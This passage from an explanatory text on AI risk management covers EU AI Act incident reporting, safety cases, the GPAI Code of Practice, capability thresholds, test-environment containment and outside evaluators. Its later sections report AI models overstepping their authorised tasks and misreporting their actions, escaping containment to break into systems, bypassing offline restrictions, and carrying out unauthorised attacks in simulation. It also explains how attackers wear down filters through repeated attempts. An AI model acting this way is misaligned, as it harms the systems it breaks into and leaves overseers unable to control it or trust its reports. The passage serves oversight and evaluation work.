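Article 73 covers serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. The provider must report an incident to the authorities as soon as it establishes that the system caused it or is reasonably likely to have caused it, and generally no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a widespread infringement or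 a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider may submit an incomplete first report.

For medical devices such as the hospital alarm, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights, because EU medical device law has its own rules for reporting deaths and injuries. Both articles apply only to high-risk systems, so in practice they will matter only once the postponed high-risk rules take effect.

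The duty to report depends on harm, and on someone connecting it with the system. If the alarm's miss rate doubles but nurses catch all the additional patients, there may be no serious incident to report. If a missed patient dies, the staff may attribute the death to the illness. Systematic monitoring under Article 72 can reveal both problems if the monitoring plan specifies what to count.

The provider must also investigate each serious incident. Until it has informed the authorities, it must not alter the system during the investigation in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. A provider that wants to roll back quickly should therefore keep a copy of the faulty version and its logs.

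### A safety case that changes with the evidence

New evidence is of little use if nobody works out which earlier conclusions it affects. A *safety case* makes this easier because it sets out the claims about a system's safety, the evidence for them and the arguments that connect the two. Bloomfield and colleagues also record *defeaters*, reasons why a claim might not hold. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the claim is false, while an undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt it without showing that it is false. Answering these doubts adds new claims and evidence to the case.

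Suppose the safety case for the hospital alarm contains the claim that the model misses at most 10 per cent of deteriorating patients, based on the test on 500 records. In May, the CUSUM chart reaches its limit, which is a rebutting defeater for that claim. The maker finds that laboratory results now arrive two hours later than before, and has the delay removed. The safety case then needs another claim, that results arrive on time, supported by evidence from a monitor that checks this daily.

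In August, the hospital finds that nurses have begun to treat flagged patients earlier. This weakens the evidence, because the outcome data may no longer show how accurate the model is. The maker can address this problem by comparing untreated patients with the same score, as Feng and colleagues do.

If too few untreated patients remain on the geriatric ward for a comparison, the maker can no longer support the claim for that ward. It then has to find other evidence, or withdraw the claim and exclude the ward from the alarm's intended purpose.

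## General-purpose models and agents

The hospital alarm has an intended purpose, and its maker can exclude the geriatric ward from it. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude have no intended purpose of this kind. EU law calls them *general-purpose AI models* because one model can competently do many different tasks. The AI Act does not define *agent*, but Nannini and colleagues describe one as an AI system that plans a task and uses other software to carry it out, with little human involvement in the steps between.

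Suppose the hospital also licenses a general-purpose assistant. Doctors use it to draft letters, nurses to translate for patients, a pharmacist to check doses and a manager to plan shifts. The alarm has to flag 90 per cent of deteriorating patients, but no single requirement of that kind could cover all four uses of the assistant.

### No baseline to compare with

Testers could test each use of a general-purpose model separately. Showing that a failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995 tests without a failure, so doing this for each of 500 kinds of task takes about 1.5 million tests. Showing it for the overall failure rate would take fewer, but that rate depends on the operational profile (how often each kind of task comes up in use), which nobody knows before release and which changes as people find new uses.

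The list of hazards is also incomplete. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers train these models on a simple objective, such as predicting the next piece of text, and discover afterwards what the models can do. Some abilities appear only when people phrase requests in new ways or train the model further. If nobody knows that a model can find security flaws in software, the risk analysis will not include the attacks the model could help with.

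Changes to general-purpose systems are therefore hard to judge. The alarm's maker can compare a retrained model with the original 92 per cent, and the EU's test for a substantial modification also refers back to the first assessment. General-purpose systems usually have no such assessment, as CERRE points out.

Companies that build products on these models also face this problem. Lee and colleagues note that a supplier may update its model without notice, so a company cannot assume that its customers are using the version it assessed.

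### Changes that leave the model alone

A model's *weights* are the numbers that training adjusts. Two systems with identical weights can have very different abilities. For example, some changes to the hospital's assistant could greatly alter what it can do without changing its weights.

| Change | What the assistant can now do | New way to cause harm |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the prescribing system | Enter a prescription | A wrong dose reaches the pharmacy although no doctor entered it |
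| Memory between conversations | Use its earlier notes | One mistaken note about an allergy affects every later answer |
| An instruction to finish tasks without asking | Work alone for hours | It sends a letter that a doctor would have corrected |
| More computing time for each answer | Solve harder problems | It succeeds at a dangerous task that it failed in a safety test |

The changes can also combine. With five optional tools, there are 32 possible sets. An assistant that can both read patients' records and send email can leak those records, which it could not do with only one of those tools.

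A model's developer can test the model with the tools it expects customers to use, but customers may connect others. Nannini and colleagues explain that when a company builds an agent on another company's model, EU law regulates the model and the whole system separately. The developer is responsible for the model, and the company that builds the agent is responsible for the whole system.

### A high-risk purpose that nobody chose

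Under Article 25(1)(c) of the AI Act, a company that changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk takes on the duties of a provider. CERRE gives the example of a company using a general-purpose system to build a tool that ranks job applicants by their CVs.

It is less clear whether a use is high-risk when a company gives all its employees a general assistant and some use it to summarise CVs or compare candidates before ranking them by hand. An applicant could miss out on an interview because a summary left out a qualification. But if every such use counted as high-risk, a great many ordinary customers would become providers, which CERRE thinks could defeat the Act's aim of matching duties to risk.

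An agent may do high-risk work without anyone having decided to use it for that purpose. Suppose a manager at the hospital asks an agent with access to the staff's email to fill a vacancy in cardiology by Friday. The agent finds 200 applications, ranks them and invites five people to an interview. The developer sold it as an office assistant, the hospital never set it up for recruitment, and the manager asked only for the vacancy to be filled. But the Act treats this work as high-risk, and nobody has tested the agent for bias. CERRE considers Article 25(1)(c) poorly suited to such cases because the purpose comes from the system's own behaviour.

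The hospital could be held responsible because it gave the agent access to the applications, but it could reply that it had only opened an email account and that the developer had added the ability to plan and act. According to Nannini and colleagues, the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, had issued no guidance on agents by early 2026.

They advise providers to start by listing all of an agent's external actions, data flows and connected systems, and all the people it affects. Such a list would show the hospital that its agent can read applications and write to applicants. The hospital could then block one or both. Testers can check a technical block, but a ban on recruitment in the terms of use works only if everyone, including the agent, follows it.

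### The EU Code of Practice

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce *systemic risks*, which are large-scale risks specific to the most advanced capabilities. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers may choose another way, the duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission can enforce them from 2 August 2026. The rules for high-risk systems, by contrast, have been postponed.

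The Code's Safety and Security chapter, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Safety & Security Chapter*, names four risks that every signatory must examine:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, and their evaluations must include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. For each of the four named risks, signatories define measurable *tiers*, based mainly on what a model can do, and describe the safeguards each tier requires. They may release a model only if they judge the risks acceptable with a safety margin, which must allow for abilities the tests missed and safeguards that people might get round.

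**Evaluation.** In a test for dangerous abilities, unlike the test of the hospital alarm, failure is the reassuring result, so a half-hearted test makes the model look safer. If a model completes a certain attack in 1 of 100 attempts, evaluators who try 20 times have only an 18 per cent chance of seeing it succeed, while a criminal who tries 1,000 times will almost certainly succeed. The Code therefore requires *elicitation*, a serious effort to bring out everything the model can do. Evaluators must at least match the skill of likely attackers and test the model with the tools it will have in practice. The Code describes 20 working days or more as appropriate for most evaluations.

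Unlike Article 9 of the Act, the Code also expressly requires developers to test their safeguards, including under attack. The more a release decision depends on a safeguard, the more thoroughly developers must test that safeguard.

By release, the developer must give the AI Office a Model Report that explains why it considers the risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning. The report must include the relevant evaluation results and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation. A developer acting in good faith may deliver the full report up to 15 working days late if it submits a shorter one at once.

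**Updates.** The table shows what triggers a fresh evaluation or report.

| Event | What the developer must do |
|---|---|
| The model reaches a point the developer fixed in advance, such as an amount of training | Run lighter, often automated, evaluations |
| Release of a new model | Complete the full assessment and the Model Report |
| A deliberate change, such as further training or new tools, that materially undermines the case for accepting the risks | Complete a new full assessment and update the report before the change reaches the market |
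| A serious incident, a near miss, a new kind of use or a better test method that has the same effect | Do the same within a reasonable time |
| Six months since the last report on one of the developer's most capable models | Update the report, unless an exception applies, for example because the model has not changed |

The developer's last justification therefore substitutes for the missing baseline. A new tool can require a new assessment even if the weights stay the same, whereas a rule based only on retraining would not require one. But the developer wrote the justification, defined the tiers and chose most of the tests, and is also the first to judge whether a change undermines them.

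The Code accepts a version of the argument that a new system is no worse than an old one, by letting a developer skip outside evaluation of a "similarly safe or safer" model. Such a model must raise no materially different risk scenarios, score at most slightly higher than an accepted model on tests of relevant abilities, and have no known differences that would materially raise the risk. The last condition is weak because it leaves out differences that nobody measured, such as the sycophancy of GPT-4o in April 2025.

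According to CERRE, developers of general-purpose models try out new versions on public comparison sites or with selected customers. As with A/B tests of high-risk systems, it can be unclear whether such a trial already counts as a release. The Act exempts testing before release, but not "testing in real-world conditions", and its special procedure for such tests covers only high-risk systems.

The deadlines for reporting serious incidents match those for high-risk systems, but developers must also report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, including one in which a model copies its own weights out of secure storage. The Code also requires developers to decide who is responsible for managing risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) says this measure needs clarification more than any other part of the commitment on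 responsibility. One way to fulfil it includes assigning responsibility for monitoring risk to a senior manager who does not run research or product development.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the chapter went far beyond industry practice at the time and could improve safety if enough developers adopted it. The experts who led the drafting assumed it would apply to 5 to 15 companies, but warned that hundreds of models could pass the 10²⁵ mark within a few years.

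### Capability thresholds and safety cases

Leading developers also set *capability thresholds* in their own safety policies. Each threshold describes a dangerous ability and the safeguards required once a model has it. When developers release a model, they usually publish its classification under these thresholds in a *system card*, a document that describes the model's tests and safeguards.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026. According to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), OpenAI classifies it as Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry. It is also the company's first public model to be rated High in AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up the development of new AI. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the Critical rating for the earlier GPT-6 Astra meant that, with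 suitable tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws and work out how to attack protected systems without human help.

OpenAI nevertheless offers GPT-6.2 Astra to ordinary paying subscribers, with wider monitoring and stricter filters. Crossing a threshold therefore did not prevent the release, but it changed what OpenAI had to justify. A safety case can set out this justification. Lee and colleagues distinguish several types of argument, and the table applies three common ones to cyberattacks. The claims in it are invented.

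| Argument | Claim | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model cannot carry out such an attack | One success in a more thorough test |
| Safeguards | Filters and monitoring stop attackers from using the ability | A reliable way round them |
| Comparison | The model adds little to the risk from models already available | Attacks that succeed only with the new model |

The comparison with older models is less convincing if nobody showed that those models were safe, and Lee and colleagues point out that the baselines in such arguments often have no formal certification. OpenAI can no longer argue that a model it classifies as Critical is unable to cause harm in cybersecurity, so much depends on the safeguards.

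Safeguards against deliberate misuse are harder to test than the hospital alarm's threshold of 30 breaths a minute, because people try to get around them. Suppose a filter misses 1 in 1,000 harmful requests. An attacker who tries 1,000 independent variations has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one through. If the developer suspends an account after ten blocked requests, the attacker's chance with that account falls to about 1 per cent. Testing single requests would give the same miss rate with or without suspensions, so testers have to imitate a persistent attacker, including by trying to open new accounts.

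### A release that OpenAI stopped

Internal tests can lead a developer to cancel a release. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been planned for October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model sometimes went beyond its authorised tasks without checking back, and did not always disclose accurately what it had done. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* adds that the model did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations.

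These problems concerned the model's behavior rather than its capability, so a capability threshold alone would not have caught them. OpenAI used the previous model as a baseline. Mint also describes a trade-off between persistence and restraint. A model that gives up less easily on a hard task is more useful, but it may carry on when it should ask for permission.

The decision is good evidence that internal evaluations can affect what a company sells, even when holding back a product is expensive. It does not show how reliably they do so. OpenAI chose the tests and set the standard, and the press reports do not name the two evaluations. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes GPT-6.2 Astra as more efficient and better at professional work, but those gains are not evidence that it stays within its authorised tasks.

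### When the test itself is dangerous

A model can do harm while people are still testing it. In 2026, OpenAI models that were meant to be contained reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Another experimental OpenAI model accessed an Australian health system database. In a training run on 20 September, an agent that was supposed to work offline bypassed its restrictions and contacted a public chatbot.

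A test environment therefore needs its own risk analysis. The hazard is that the model could act on real systems, and the controls include isolation, monitoring and a way to stop the run. As with the alarm, testers have to check that each control is in place and works. Mint reported that in the September case, monitoring alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes, but the run stopped only about two and a half hours later.

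Containment results for an old model may not apply to a new one either. If an environment contained last year's model in every test, this may be because the model could not find a way out. A more capable model might find one, so the developer should test how secure the environment is before evaluating the model's most dangerous abilities there.

Isolation makes an environment safer but also less like real use, and a model may detect that it is being tested. Bloomberg reports that OpenAI resumed training its most capable systems only after cutting off their internet access. As a compromise, testers can simulate outside systems. The UK's AI Security Institute did this to compare models without putting any real system at risk, and found that GPT-6 Astra was more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks. The simulation still has to be cut off from the real internet,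 and someone has to verify that it is.

### Outside evaluators

One reason for outside evaluation is that developers have a commercial interest in the results of their own tests. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives another reason, which is that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help attackers or competitors. Outside evaluators with access to this information can check the company's reasoning and publish their conclusions.

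In October 2026, Anthropic began to give such access to METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates advanced AI models. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture remain closed to them. Anthropic is developing three levels of access:

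| Level | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations, such as SecureBio's review of a chapter on chemical and biological weapons | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic may require redactions, which evaluators can challenge in public |
| Third, used by METR | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second level |

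OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

Evaluators' access to information is one of the main points of dispute. Reuters describes disagreements over information that is both a trade secret and relevant to a model's risks. If evaluators cannot see how a model was trained, they may be unable to tell whether a good result reflects safe behaviour or training on similar tests. METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and disclose the limits on access and any redactions. Disclosure would at least let readers know what the evaluators could not examine.

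Outside evaluators are harder to keep independent while the companies they evaluate choose them. An evaluator that expects to lose access after a critical report has a reason to be lenient, even if it has no financial ties to the company. Medical device manufacturers also choose and pay the notified bodies that assess their products, but a public authority must first designate those bodies and can withdraw the designation. The Code requires outside evaluators to be financially, operationally and managerially independent of the developer. It lets developers go without outside evaluators if an early search finds nobody qualified, but they must then take the additional uncertainty into account.

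Even an independent evaluator with full access lacks an agreed standard to test against. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, stresses that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). If two evaluators use different tasks and tools, one may find a dangerous ability that the other misses, and a buyer cannot compare their reports on two models. Fixed tests would make results comparable, but scores can be inflated if the test material was in a model's training data, so evaluators also need hidden tests and the freedom to investigate anything unexpected.

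By December 2026, developers that follow the EU Code had committed to outside evaluation, subject to the Code's exceptions. In the United States, outside evaluation depended on voluntary arrangements, such as those with METR, and on the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which several leading companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. None of these arrangements sets a common test that a model must pass before release.
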